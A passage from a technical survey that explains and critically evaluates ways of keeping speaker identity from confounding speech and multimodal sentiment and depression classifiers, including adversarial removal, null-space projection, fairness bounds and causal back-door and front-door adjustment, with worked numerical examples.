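Adversarial removal changes the representation itself. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to identify the speaker from the representation, while training pushes the encoder towards outputs on which the adversary fails. Let $L_y$ be the loss on the main task, $L_s$ the adversary's loss in naming the speaker, $\theta$ the encoder's parameters and $\psi$ the adversary's. One training step of size $\eta$ is

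$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\eta\,\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial\psi},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

The minus sign in front of $\alpha$ makes the training adversarial. The adversary is updated to lower $L_s$ and the encoder to raise it, with a strength set by $\alpha$.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to do this, the gradient reversal layer. It sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes the representation on unchanged, but during backpropagation it multiplies the gradient by $-\alpha$. No ordinary function leaves its input unchanged and has a negative slope, so *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) calls the layer a "pseudo-function". The layer lets standard software train the encoder, the main classifier and the adversary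 together.

Gradient reversal rewards any mistake by the adversary. An encoder could make Ana's clips look like Ben's and Ben's like Ana's, which would raise the adversary's loss while leaving the two just as easy to tell apart. Choi, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SISER*, instead train the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output,

$$H=-\sum_s P(s\mid r)\log P(s\mid r),$$

where $P(s\mid r)$ is the probability that the adversary assigns to speaker $s$ given the representation $r$. Entropy is highest when all speakers seem equally likely.

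Choi and colleagues tested both versions on emotional speech from IEMOCAP's ten actors, always on an actor absent from training. Accuracy, averaged over four emotions, was 56.46% for a pretrained speech network without an adversary, 56.95% with gradient reversal and 60.63% with entropy. But the scores they list for the ten rounds of cross-validation show almost no benefit. The entropy version averages 59.6% in these rounds, not the 62.73% stated in the paper. The network without an adversary averages 59.2% and did better in six of the ten rounds. Choi and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could still identify the speakers.

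Yeh and colleagues tested gradient reversal on their depression models. In the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model, it lowered speaker identification accuracy from 90.95% to 67.25%, still far above the 2.6% expected from guessing. The test speakers for this measurement were also in the training data. On new speakers, the same model's accuracy in detecting depression rose from 58.74% to 62.36%. But of all six model versions, three improved on new speakers and three got worse. The best model was among those that got worse, dropping from 70.31% to 66.57%.

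The effect of adversarial pressure may depend on which layers it acts on. In *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*, Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023) used the same collection of interviews and applied more pressure to a network's early layers than to its later ones. This halved speaker-identification accuracy and gave an F1 score of 0.7349, 3.7% better than the best earlier audio-only result.

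*Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (Mi, Ma and Toda, 2026) reports a more consistent gain. Its models learned to recognize emotions from speech in four languages and were tested on a fifth. Adding a gradient-reversal speaker classifier raised average recall from 80.11% to 82.26% and improved results in all nine combinations of languages. Some of the test sets were tiny, though. The French one had 42 clips, and the gain in each French test equals one clip. The Mandarin tests are better evidence, with 1,400 clips and gains of 1.7 to 2.2 points. The models trained on about 290 speakers instead of IEMOCAP's eight, which may have helped the speaker classifier learn traits that vary between people in general.

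### Identity that the adversary misses

An adversary's failure during training doesn't prove that the information is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, with an adversary that predicted the writer's race (inferred from dialect and location). Half of the tweets belonged to each group, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict race from its output. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, but it reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%.

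The same thing happened in three other pairings of task and attribute, where the attacker's accuracy was between 57.3% and 63.1%. This is probably because the encoder is trained only against the adversary's current state, while both keep changing. The attacker is trained on a fixed encoder, so it can learn to detect whatever information remains. Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had merely failed to generalise from its training tweets, but attackers also succeeded on those tweets.

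Adversarial training did remove some information, since the attacker reached 64.5% accuracy on an encoder trained without an adversary. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy further, to 54.8%, but accuracy on the emoji task fell from 67.4% to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the network couldn't learn the main task at all.

Elazar and Goldberg also made a version of the data in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. This resembles the imbalance between Ana and Ben. They tested the attacker on balanced data so that it couldn't infer race from sentiment. It recovered race with 73.5% accuracy without adversarial training and 60.6% with it. Larger adversaries and stronger adversarial pressure left more information about race in the representation.

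### How removal can damage a good model

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a weak adversary is not the only problem. Removal methods locate the unwanted information with a classifier, which may use the wrong features. They prove this for a case that should be easy, in which the task and the unwanted concept occupy separate dimensions and the concept can be predicted perfectly from its own. A linear classifier trained to keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples can still give weight to the task dimensions, because using them increases that distance if they also help to separate those examples.

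Null-space projection, another removal method, shows the damage plainly. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, takes the direction $w$ that the classifier uses (scaled to length 1) and deletes that direction from the representation $z$:

$$z'=z-(w\cdot z)\,w.$$

Suppose $z$ has one dimension for sentiment, $z_1$, and one for identity, $z_2$. If $w=(0,1)$, the projection deletes identity and leaves sentiment alone. If the classifier has instead learned the tilted direction $w=(0.6,0.8)$, the new sentiment value is

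$$z_1'=0.64\,z_1-0.48\,z_2.$$

A mildly positive clip with $z_1=0.5$ now gets a value of −0.16 if the speaker has $z_2=1$, and 0.80 if the speaker has $z_2=-1$. A sentiment classifier that relied only on the first dimension would give different answers for different speakers. Researchers usually repeat the projection several times to remove what is left, but here a second projection in a new direction would delete everything, including sentiment.

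Kumar and colleagues saw both kinds of damage in experiments with classifiers that did not initially use the concept. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, null-space projection eventually reduced accuracy to chance whenever the concept and the label were correlated. Stopping the projection early did not solve the problem. In one artificial dataset, changing only the concept moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when its accuracy began to drop.

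Adversarial removal reduced reliance on the concept in the contradiction task but did not eliminate it. It made no significant difference in three other datasets, including one on sentiment and race in tweets. It also caused a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it. The proofs assume a fixed representation and the experiments do not, but both use only binary labels and concepts.

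Kumar and colleagues therefore propose measuring how the final classifier behaves on examples that break the misleading link. For Ana and Ben, these would be Ana's negative clips and Ben's positive ones. If the classifier's accuracy on such examples is $A$ and that of a classifier known not to use the concept is $A^*$, the spuriousness score is

$$\left|1-\frac{A}{A^*}\right|.$$

If a model got 45% of these clips right and a clean classifier would get 75%, the model would score 0.4. Kumar and colleagues obtain the clean classifier by training on data where the concept has only one value. For speaker identity, that would mean training on a single person, and MOSI has only about 25 clips per person.

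### The cost of complete erasure

Even a perfect removal method would lose some information about sentiment when speakers differ in how often they are positive, because sentiment is then evidence of who is speaking. For example, if Ana is positive in 80% of her clips and Ben in 20% of his, someone who knew only the sentiment of each clip could guess "Ana" for positive clips and "Ben" for negative ones and be right 80% of the time.

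Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculate the least error this can cause. If the predictions are independent of identity, the model must label the same share $q$ of each person's clips positive. Ana's true share is 0.8. Even if the model places its positive labels as well as possible, the share of her clips that it gets wrong is at least the difference between 0.8 and $q$. The same holds for Ben, so

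$$\text{Err}_{\text{Ana}}\ge|0.8-q|,\qquad \text{Err}_{\text{Ben}}\ge|q-0.2|.$$

The distance from 0.8 to $q$ and on to 0.2 can't be shorter than the direct distance from 0.8 to 0.2. Therefore

$$\text{Err}_{\text{Ana}}+\text{Err}_{\text{Ben}}\ \ge\ |0.8-q|+|q-0.2|\ \ge\ 0.6.$$

The error rate is at least 30% for at least one person, and if each person has the same number of clips, overall accuracy can't exceed 70%. A model could reach that limit by labelling half of each person's clips positive and misjudging only 15 of each person's 50. More data or a larger network can't raise this limit, because the argument doesn't depend on how the model works.

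The minimum error is lower when erasure is incomplete. In a more general version of the result, the summed error is at least $0.6 - d$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two people's representations. This distance is 0 if the representations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. With equally many clips from each person, the best possible attacker identifies the speaker correctly with probability $(1+d)/2$. If that attacker is right 60% of the time, $d$ is 0.2 and the errors sum to at least 0.4. The lower limit falls to 0 only when $d$ reaches 0.6, at which point the best attacker is right 80% of the time.

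With many speakers, the average error is at least the average distance between each speaker's positive share $p_i$ and the common share $q$. A rough estimate is that shares in MOSI typically differ from the overall share by 15 percentage points. The average distance would then be about 12 points, so complete erasure would cap accuracy at about 88%. Self-MM reaches 83.9%, so the cap alone would not rule out current scores, though real models would also make other errors.

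The limit is much stricter for depression, because each person in the interviews has one diagnosis. The true share is 1 for a depressed speaker and 0 for a healthy one, so the error rates on the two speakers sum to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. If an adversary fully succeeded on the training speakers, the model could not learn the diagnosis from them.

A similar limit applies to scores on a scale. According to *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021), the overall error is at least the smaller group's share of the data multiplied by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' labels. This distance measures how far one set of labels must move to match the other. If two speakers have the same number of clips, and one speaker's sentiment scores are the other's shifted by two points, the average error is at least one point on MOSI's scale from −3 to +3.

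### Independence given the label

Full independence requires more than removing a shortcut. Suppose the rule based on wording, which is right on 75% of anyone's clips, is equally accurate on positive and negative ones. It uses nothing about the speaker, but it violates full independence because it labels 65% of Ana's clips positive and 35% of Ben's. These rates differ because Ana is positive more often than Ben. The rule's error rates on Ana's and Ben's clips sum to 0.5, which is lower than any fully independent model could achieve.

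A better requirement is the condition that Spisak tests, $\hat y\perp S\mid y$, which lets predictions depend on the speaker only through the label. The wording rule meets it because it predicts "positive" for 75% of positive clips and 25% of negative clips, whoever is speaking. The glasses rule fails because it predicts "positive" for all of Ana's positive clips and "negative" for all of Ben's positive clips.

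To see why the lower limit vanishes, let $t$ be the share of positive clips that a model labels positive and $u$ the share of negative clips that it labels positive. Under the condition, these are the same for both speakers. The difference between the shares of their clips that the model labels positive is then

$$(0.8-0.2)(t-u)=0.6\,(t-u).$$

A perfect model has $t=1$ and $u=0$, so its predictions differ between Ana and Ben by exactly as much as the true labels do. The requirement therefore allows a model with no errors, though it doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

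Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train for this condition with two adversaries. One tries to predict a person's group from the representations of positive examples and the other from those of negative examples. With $S$ as the group and $a_1$ and $a_0$ as the adversaries, the objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\max_{a_0,a_1}\ \text{BER}(f(g(X)),y)-\alpha\big[\text{BER}_{y=0}(a_0(g(X)),S)+\text{BER}_{y=1}(a_1(g(X)),S)\big].$$

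BER, the balanced error rate, is the sum of the error rates on the two classes. Using it prevents a common class from dominating the loss. In experiments on two datasets about demographic groups, the method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier methods when the data were balanced. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalised the groups' error rates, but its overall accuracy was lower.

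Applying this to speakers requires a speaker name and a sentiment label for every training clip, though neither is needed once the model is in use. It also requires enough clips of each speaker with each label. An adversary would have only ten positive clips of Ben from which to learn how he sounds when pleased. Dividing a typical MOSI speaker's clips among seven sentiment levels would leave three or four per level. The labels must also be free of rater bias.

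The condition offers no protection when each person has only one diagnosis. A depression model could memorise each training speaker's voice, look up the diagnosis and encode only that in its representation. The representation would then be identical for all depressed speakers and identical for all healthy ones. Both adversaries would fail, even though the model had learned nothing that applies to a new patient.

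## Averaging over speakers by causal adjustment

Researchers can work out what a cue means for each speaker separately and then average over the speakers, instead of removing the speaker from the representation. Medical researchers do something similar when they study exercise. Within each age group, they compare people who exercise with people who don't, and then they average the results across groups so that they don't mistake differences in age for an effect of exercise.

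### The causal graph and the do-operator

Xu and colleagues describe the speaker problem as a causal graph with four variables: the input $X$, the speaker $Z$, the representation $M$ and the prediction $Y$. The arrows are

$$Z\to X,\qquad Z\to M\leftarrow X,\qquad M\to Y\leftarrow Z.$$

The speaker affects the input because people express themselves differently. The speaker also affects the representation, because a model learns the habits of the people it was trained on. Finally, the speaker affects the prediction, because the model learns how positive those people usually were.

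The path from $X$ through $M$ to $Y$ carries the evidence the model should use. A path that starts with an arrow pointing into $X$, such as $X\leftarrow Z\to Y$, is a back-door path.

In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses an operation written $do(x)$ to separate the effect of $X$ from the correlations that such paths create. It deletes whatever normally determines $X$, sets $X$ to the value $x$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrow from $Z$ to $X$. $P(\text{positive}\mid\text{loud})$ is the share of loud clips that are positive, while $P(\text{positive}\mid do(\text{loud}))$ is the share of all clips that would be positive if every clip were made loud, whoever was speaking.

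Pearl shows that ordinary data are enough to calculate this second quantity if researchers have measured the right variables. These variables must not be effects of $X$, and together they must block every back-door path. In the graph, the speaker alone meets both requirements, which gives the back-door formula:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z).$$

An ordinary prediction is also an average over speakers, but with different weights:

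$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,z)\,P(z\mid X).$$

The ordinary weight $P(z\mid X)$ is the probability that the input $X$ came from speaker $z$. Adjustment replaces it with $P(z)$, the speaker's share of all clips.

### Two speakers, loud and quiet

Suppose speakers A and B have 100 clips each. A is loud in 90 of them and B in 10. A is positive in 80% of clips whether loud or quiet, and B in 20%, so loudness has no connection with sentiment for either of them. But 90 of the 100 loud clips come from A, so in the pooled data

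$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{loud})=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74,$$

$$P(\text{positive}\mid\text{quiet})=0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2=0.26.$$

A model that receives only the volume would learn that loud means positive, and it would be right on 74% of these clips. Adjustment gives each speaker a weight of one half, because each contributed half of the clips. The adjusted probability of a positive label is then $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.50$ for both loud and quiet clips, so volume no longer predicts sentiment.

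In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) explain that in linear models the size of such an error is the confounder's association with the label multiplied by its association with the input. Here, the share of clips that are positive is 0.6 higher for A than for B, and the share of clips that come from A is 0.8 higher among loud clips than among quiet ones. The product is 0.48, which equals the difference between 0.74 and 0.26. The error would be zero if the speakers were equally positive or equally loud.

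Adjustment preserves a real effect. Suppose being loud raised the share of positive clips by 10 points for each speaker, to 90% for A and 30% for B. The pooled shares would be 84% for loud clips and 26% for quiet ones, an apparent effect of 58 points. After adjustment, they would be 60% and 50%, a difference of 10 points.

The calculation requires clips of every speaker at every value of the cue. If A had been loud in all 100 clips, the data would contain no evidence about A speaking quietly. The glasses example has this problem because Ben always wears glasses and Ana never does.

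The problem is worse when $X$ is a whole clip instead of one cue. A face usually identifies its owner, so the formula requires the probability that a clip is positive when it shows Ana's face and the speaker is Ben. Since no such clips exist, a model can estimate this probability only by assuming something about how a speaker's identity and expression combine.

### Adjustment used only for prediction

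Landeiro and Culotta use the back-door formula to make text classifiers more robust, and they make no causal claims. Their confounder is known during training but not when the classifier is in use. In one experiment, a classifier had to tell from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The method has two steps:

1. Train a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability, on the words and two extra features that encode gender.
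2. For a new person, calculate the prediction once for each gender and average the two, weighted by each gender's share of the training data.

They selected users so that the link between gender and city differed between the training and test data. When it differed greatly, the strongest version of the adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When the link stayed the same, adjustment lowered accuracy by up to about 2 points. Across this task and a film review sentiment task, the adjusted classifier was significantly better in 19 comparisons, significantly worse in 8, and not significantly different in 5. Landeiro and Culotta's earlier version of the work, *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, reports an increase from 60% to 81% in one setting.

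Most of the benefit must come from the first step. Averaging over the genders can move the threshold between the cities, but it can't change which of two people has the higher probability of living in New York, because the same increasing curve converts everyone's word score into a probability. Landeiro and Culotta explain that words that merely indicate gender receive smaller weights once gender is a feature. Similarly, if a model received the names of A and B in training, putting weight on loudness would not help it fit the training data.

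Adjusting for speaker is harder than adjusting for gender. Both genders appear in the training and test data, as do both sources of the clinical notes in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), which uses the same method. In a speaker-disjoint test, however, the average is over training speakers, who do not include the person in the test clip.

### From facial movements to sentiment

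*Causal Intervention for Subject-Deconfounded Facial Action Unit Recognition* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) applies the back-door formula to people's identities in CISNet, a model that recognises facial action units, which sentiment models often use as input. In the paper's example, one woman raises her inner brows when she smiles, so a model trained on her images may learn to predict the two movements together for everyone.

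For each person in the training set, CISNet stores a prototype, which is the average representation of that person's images. For a new image, it computes a weighted mix of the prototypes and passes the mix to the classifier along with the image's own representation.

Chen and colleagues tested CISNet on people absent from its training data. With one standard image network, it raised the average F1 score from 60.6 to 64.3 on BP4D, a dataset of 41 young adults, and from 57.4 to 64.7 on DISFA, which has 26 adults. Across networks of three sizes, the gains were 2.3 to 3.9 points on BP4D and 6.2 to 8.8 on DISFA. Everyone in BP4D performed the same eight tasks, so identity is not confounded with material as it is in MOSI, where reviewers discuss different films. But Chen and colleagues did not test a version with the same extra layers but meaningless prototypes, so some of the gain could come from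 the larger network.

Xu and colleagues adapted this design to words, voice and face. Their module, SuCI (short for Subject Causal Intervention), attaches to an existing sentiment model and works as follows:

1. **Speaker feature.** For each modality, SuCI takes a weighted average of the measurements over the whole clip. A small network turns the three averages into one vector $s$, which is meant to describe the speaker.
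2. **Discriminators.** A speaker discriminator learns to name the speaker from $s$. A task discriminator should give every sentiment class the same probability, so that $s$ contains identity but no sentiment.
3. **Prototypes.** The average of $s$ over all training clips of speaker $i$ is that speaker's prototype $z_i$. SuCI updates the prototypes after each pass through the training data.
4. **Combination.** SuCI adds a weighted sum of the prototypes to the base model's representation $m$.

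With $D_s$ and $D_t$ as the two discriminators, $y_s$ as the speaker's name and $C_t$ as the number of sentiment classes, the loss for the speaker feature is

$$L_{\text{sub}}=\text{CE}\big(D_s(s),y_s\big)+\text{MSE}\big(D_t(s),1/C_t\big).$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when $D_s$ gives the right speaker a high probability. MSE is the mean squared distance from equal probabilities. SuCI trains on the sum of this loss and the usual sentiment loss. It collects speaker identity in a separate vector and uses it in the prediction, whereas adversarial removal tries to eliminate speaker identity.

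The two discriminators' objectives conflict when speakers differ in how positive they are, because a feature that distinguishes Ana from Ben then also predicts sentiment. The published loss also trains the task discriminator only to output equal probabilities, which it can do without using $s$.

### The approximation inside SuCI

An exact average would require running the model once for every training speaker, which would mean hundreds of runs per clip on MOSEI. Xu and colleagues avoid this with the normalised weighted geometric mean, which averages scores before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction,

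$$\sum_z p(z)\,\sigma(a_z)\;\approx\;\sigma\Big(\sum_z p(z)\,a_z\Big),$$

where $a_z$ is the model's score given speaker $z$, and $\sigma$ converts a score to a probability. If two equally common speakers gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the exact average would be 0.70 and the approximation 0.75.

SuCI then simplifies further by adding the speakers' contribution to that of the clip:

$$W_m m+W_h\sum_i \psi_i\,p(z_i)\,z_i.$$

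The matrices $W_m$ and $W_h$ are learned, and $p(z_i)$ is speaker $i$'s share of the training clips. The attention weights $\psi_i$ sum to 1 and depend on how well the clip's representation $m$ matches each prototype.

Xu and colleagues designed SuCI to handle differences in speakers' style. However, a contribution that is only added can represent a speaker's average sentiment but not their style, because it can't change what a grimace means. The clip and the speakers interact only through the attention weights.

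Wang and colleagues raised the problem of variation between speakers in 2016, when they tested for a link between speaker and sentiment in MOSI and proposed Select-Additive Learning as a remedy. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that their paper is the first to reveal this problem in the field and to identify speakers as confounders. CISNet had also already introduced the prototypes and attention formula that SuCI uses. SuCI's contributions are extending the method to three modalities and using discriminators to build the speaker feature.

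### Results with five sentiment models

Xu and colleagues added SuCI to five published models. The table shows Acc2 in percent without and with it.

| Training → test data | MulT | MISA | Self-MM | MMIM | DMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI → MOSI | 82.6 → 83.4 | 81.8 → 83.3 | 83.9 → 84.3 | 84.1 → 84.9 | 83.3 → 84.6 |
| MOSEI → MOSEI | 82.1 → 83.2 | 82.3 → 83.5 | 83.9 → 84.2 | 84.4 → 85.5 | 84.1 → 85.8 |
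| UR-FUNNY → UR-FUNNY | 66.65 → 67.88 | 67.34 → 68.96 | 68.77 → 69.72 | 69.53 → 70.92 | 68.70 → 70.84 |
| MOSI → MOSEI | 77.6 → 80.2 | 77.2 → 78.9 | 78.5 → 79.5 | 79.6 → 82.5 | 80.8 → 82.4 |
| MOSEI → MOSI | 80.2 → 81.7 | 80.5 → 82.2 | 82.0 → 82.7 | 82.5 → 83.4 | 81.6 → 83.0 |

Accuracy rose in all 25 comparisons. Within MOSI, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.5 points, or about three to ten of the 686 test clips, which may not exceed sampling error. Xu and colleagues report an overall gain of 4.8% on MOSI, but this is the sum of the five models' gains, which average about one point.

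The gains were larger for models trained on MOSI and tested on MOSEI (1.0 to 2.9 points) than for the reverse (0.7 to 1.7 points). Without SuCI, models trained on MOSI scored on average 4.6 points lower on MOSEI than models trained on MOSEI itself. SuCI reduced this gap to 3.7 points, or by about a fifth.

These larger gains don't show that SuCI mainly helps with new speakers. The ordinary MOSI test set already shares no videos with the training set, so nearly all of its speakers are new. Moving to MOSEI also changes the topics and recording conditions, and SuCI might help with those changes too.

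### What the ablations show

Xu and colleagues also tested altered versions of SuCI on MISA and DMD. With random vectors in place of the prototypes, the models were 2.3 to 4.9 points less accurate than without SuCI. That range excludes DMD's accuracy of 84.05% on UR-FUNNY, which is probably a misprint because it is 13 points above every other result on that dataset.

Xu and colleagues take the large drop with random vectors as support for their prototypes. However, a model could have ignored useless vectors by setting $W_h$ to zero, so the drop suggests that training didn't filter them out. We learn little about why the real prototypes help by comparing them with vectors that do harm.

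A better comparison uses prototypes from an algorithm that grouped similar clips without using speakers' names. These prototypes gave 31% to 67% of SuCI's gain. On MOSI, for example, MISA went from 81.8% to 82.8% with the cluster prototypes and to 83.3% with the speaker prototypes. Speaker labels therefore seem to help, but part of the improvement doesn't require them. Some clusters may still have matched individual speakers.

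Leaving the words out of the speaker feature reduced performance more than leaving out the voice or the face. MISA's gain on MOSI fell from 1.5 points to 0.6 without the words, to 0.9 without the voice and to 1.1 without the face. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because words are unevenly distributed between speakers. In MOSI, those words include the names of films and actors, so the "speaker" prototypes may partly represent what people were reviewing.

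### Does attention undo the adjustment?

In the back-door formula, the weights on the speakers are the same for every clip. In SuCI they are $\psi_i\,p(z_i)$, and $\psi_i$ depends on the clip. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(z_i\mid X)\propto P(X\mid z_i)\,p(z_i).$$

If attention is high for speakers who often produce clips like this one, $\psi_i$ acts as $P(X\mid z_i)$. The product is then proportional to $P(z_i\mid X)$, the weight that adjustment was supposed to replace. In the example of A and B, suppose the attention weights for a loud clip are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Both speakers have the same number of clips, so after rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the average is again $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$.

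Nothing in the method prevents SuCI's attention from working this way, though it doesn't have to. The sentiment loss favors any weights that help predict the training labels, and in the example those would be the unadjusted weights.

SuCI also never learns the separate estimates for each speaker, $P(Y\mid X,z)$, that real adjustment averages. It uses speakers' names only to build the speaker features and prototypes. When it predicts the sentiment of a training clip, it uses the same mix of all prototypes that it would use for a speaker it had never seen. Landeiro and Culotta instead give their classifier each training person's true gender, so it can learn what words mean among people of the same gender.

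Two further ablations suggest that the back-door formula doesn't explain the gains:

- **Without the attention weights.** The added sum becomes the same vector for every clip, so it can't provide any evidence about a particular clip. SuCI still kept between 60% and 76% of its gain.
- **Without $p(z_i)$.** Accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, although $P(z)$ is what distinguishes adjustment from ordinary prediction. The effect would be small in any case if speakers had similar numbers of clips.

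The gain that remains without attention could come from differences between training runs, or from the extra losses, if they change layers that the base model also uses. SuCI may be a useful addition to these models, but its results are weak evidence that causal adjustment works.

### What the graph leaves out

The back-door formula gives the causal effect only if adjusting for the speaker blocks every back-door path. MOSI helps here because nearly every speaker appears in only one video, so comparing clips of the same speaker also holds the film, room and camera constant.

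Averaging over speakers doesn't adjust for anything that changes during a video. A reviewer might speak more loudly about the acting than about the plot, and also like the acting more. The topic would then be a confounder, linking loudness to positive sentiment within that reviewer's own clips. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) uses the back-door formula for multimodal sentiment analysis, but treats shortcut features as the confounder instead of speakers. The choice of confounder is an assumption that researchers bring to the data, and Pearl notes that no single causal assumption of this kind can be tested in isolation.

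Adjusting for every available variable isn't a safe alternative. Pearl warns that adjusting for some variables increases bias, and Landeiro and Culotta found that controlling for certain variables made their classifiers less accurate.

The graph also uses "speaker" to mean both the person in the clip, who determines the words, voice and face, and the people whose clips shaped the model's parameters. After training, the person in a new clip can affect the prediction only through the input, so the direct arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ must refer to the training speakers. The back-door formula treats the two as one variable.

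If $Y$ is the label instead of the prediction, the confounding may disappear. If MOSI's raters knew nothing about a speaker beyond the clip, identity could affect their rating only through the clip, so the clip as a whole would have no back-door path and $P(Y\mid do(X))$ would equal $P(Y\mid X)$. A single cue such as loudness could still be confounded, because the speaker also influences the wording, which affects the rating. On this view, models fail on new speakers because they have learned the meaning of clips from too few people.

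### Unrecorded confounders and front-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment sums over the values of the confounder, so it is impossible if nobody recorded them. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as an obstacle to using the method in machine learning. Although Xu and colleagues call speakers "unobserved confounders", the data used to train SuCI includes the name of each clip's speaker, but not the speaker's passing mood or social background.

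*Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) turns to front-door adjustment for this reason. The method uses a mediator $M$, a variable through which $X$ affects $Y$. According to *Cross-modal Causal Intervention for Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* (2025), there must be no open back-door path between $X$ and $M$, and adjusting for $X$ must block every back-door path from $M$ to $Y$. The mediator must also carry the entire effect of $X$ on $Y$. Under these conditions,

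$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_m P(m\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',m)\,P(x').$$

The inner sum is a back-door adjustment that gives the effect of $M$ on $Y$. The outer sum combines it with the effect of $X$ on $M$.

For example, suppose a pill works only by raising the level of a drug in the blood. Wealthy people are more likely to take it and more likely to recover anyway, but nobody recorded wealth. Half of the patients take the pill. The drug level is high in 80% of those who do and 20% of those who don't. Recovery rates are as follows:

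| | High drug level | Low drug level |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 80% | 60% |
| Didn't take it | 40% | 20% |

A direct comparison gives recovery rates of 76% with the pill and 24% without it. Front-door adjustment first averages each column, which gives 60% for a high drug level and 40% for a low one. The recovery rate would be $0.8\times60\%+0.2\times40\%=56\%$ if everyone took the pill and 44% if nobody did. The pill's real effect is 12 points, and the other 40 points of the original 52-point gap come from wealth.

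Zhu and colleagues combine both kinds of adjustment in DCAN, their 2026 model for judging personality from video. Its back-door module adjusts for age, gender and race, using a visual and an audio prototype for each combination. For text, the module looks for words whose frequency differs between demographic groups. The front-door module is meant to adjust for unrecorded factors such as emotional state. It represents the mediator and the typical inputs $x'$ with two sets of prototypes, both built by clustering the training data.

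DCAN doesn't satisfy the conditions for front-door adjustment. In the graph by Zhu and colleagues, unrecorded states affect both the input and the mediator, which creates a back-door path between them. Likewise, the formula in the pill example would no longer isolate the effect of the pill if wealth also changed how much of the drug the body absorbs.

DCAN also has the attention problem. Its back-door module weights prototypes by attention alone and leaves out $P(z)$. Its front-door module also uses attention to average over $x'$, so the result depends on the clip, whereas the formula averages over all inputs in the same way for every clip.

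One of the two datasets has a more basic problem. Zhu and colleagues collected 839 videos of students and measured the students' personalities with a questionnaire. Editing a student's video wouldn't change the questionnaire answers, so the video has no causal effect on the label for adjustment to estimate. Personality influences the video, so a model can still predict personality well from the video without finding an effect of $X$ on $Y$. The other dataset, CFI-V2, is labeled with viewers' impressions, which a change to the video could affect.

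On CFI-V2, DCAN reached 92.11% accuracy, 0.12 points above the best earlier model. Accuracy is one minus the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, and all ten models scored between 91.2% and 92.1%. Removing both causal modules reduced accuracy to 91.47% but slightly raised the share of variance explained, from 0.5446 to 0.5454. On the student videos, accuracy fell from 92.90% to 90.92%.

DCAN outperformed earlier models when Zhu and colleagues trained it on one group of people and tested it on another. Trained on white people from CFI-V2 and tested on Asian people, it reached 93.2%, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier model. On the student videos, trained on males and tested on females, it reached 93.9%, compared with 90.6%. DCAN scored higher on both tests than on the ordinary ones, so these splits were apparently no harder for it. The models compared also differ in more than their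 causal modules.

### What an average says about a new speaker

Even exact adjustment doesn't always give the best prediction for a new speaker. Suppose a loud clip arrives from someone unlike A or B. If loud people in general tend to be more positive, the unadjusted figure of 0.74 may be the better guess, because loudness indicates what kind of person is speaking. If A just happened to be both loud and positive, 0.50 is better. Clips from only two speakers, however many there are, can't show which is true. The results of Landeiro and Culotta follow the same pattern. Adjustment helped when the link between confounder and label changed, and hurt slightly when it didn't.

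Averaging can also lose information when speakers' styles differ. If loudness indicates praise in one speaker and complaint in another, the two effects can cancel out, and the adjusted model will ignore loudness. That may be best for an unfamiliar speaker, but a personalised model could use loudness as evidence. Training on more speakers should make the average more reliable, and Xu and colleagues found that SuCI's gains on UR-FUNNY generally rose with the number of training speakers.

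The adjustment weights each speaker by $P(z)$, their share of the clips, so someone who posts long videos counts more than someone who posts short ones. If A had 300 clips and B had 100, the adjusted share of positive clips would be 65% instead of 50%. Weighting the speakers equally would make more sense when predicting for a new person, unless talkative people are also more likely to use the system.

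## Subtracting or down-weighting the shortcut

Erasing identity and averaging over speakers both require the speakers' names during training, but another approach can work without them. Researchers first train a limited model that can use little except the shortcut, such as one that receives the transcript but not the voice or face. They then either subtract its prediction from that of a full model or, when training the full model, give less weight to the clips the limited model gets right.

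### Origins in visual question answering

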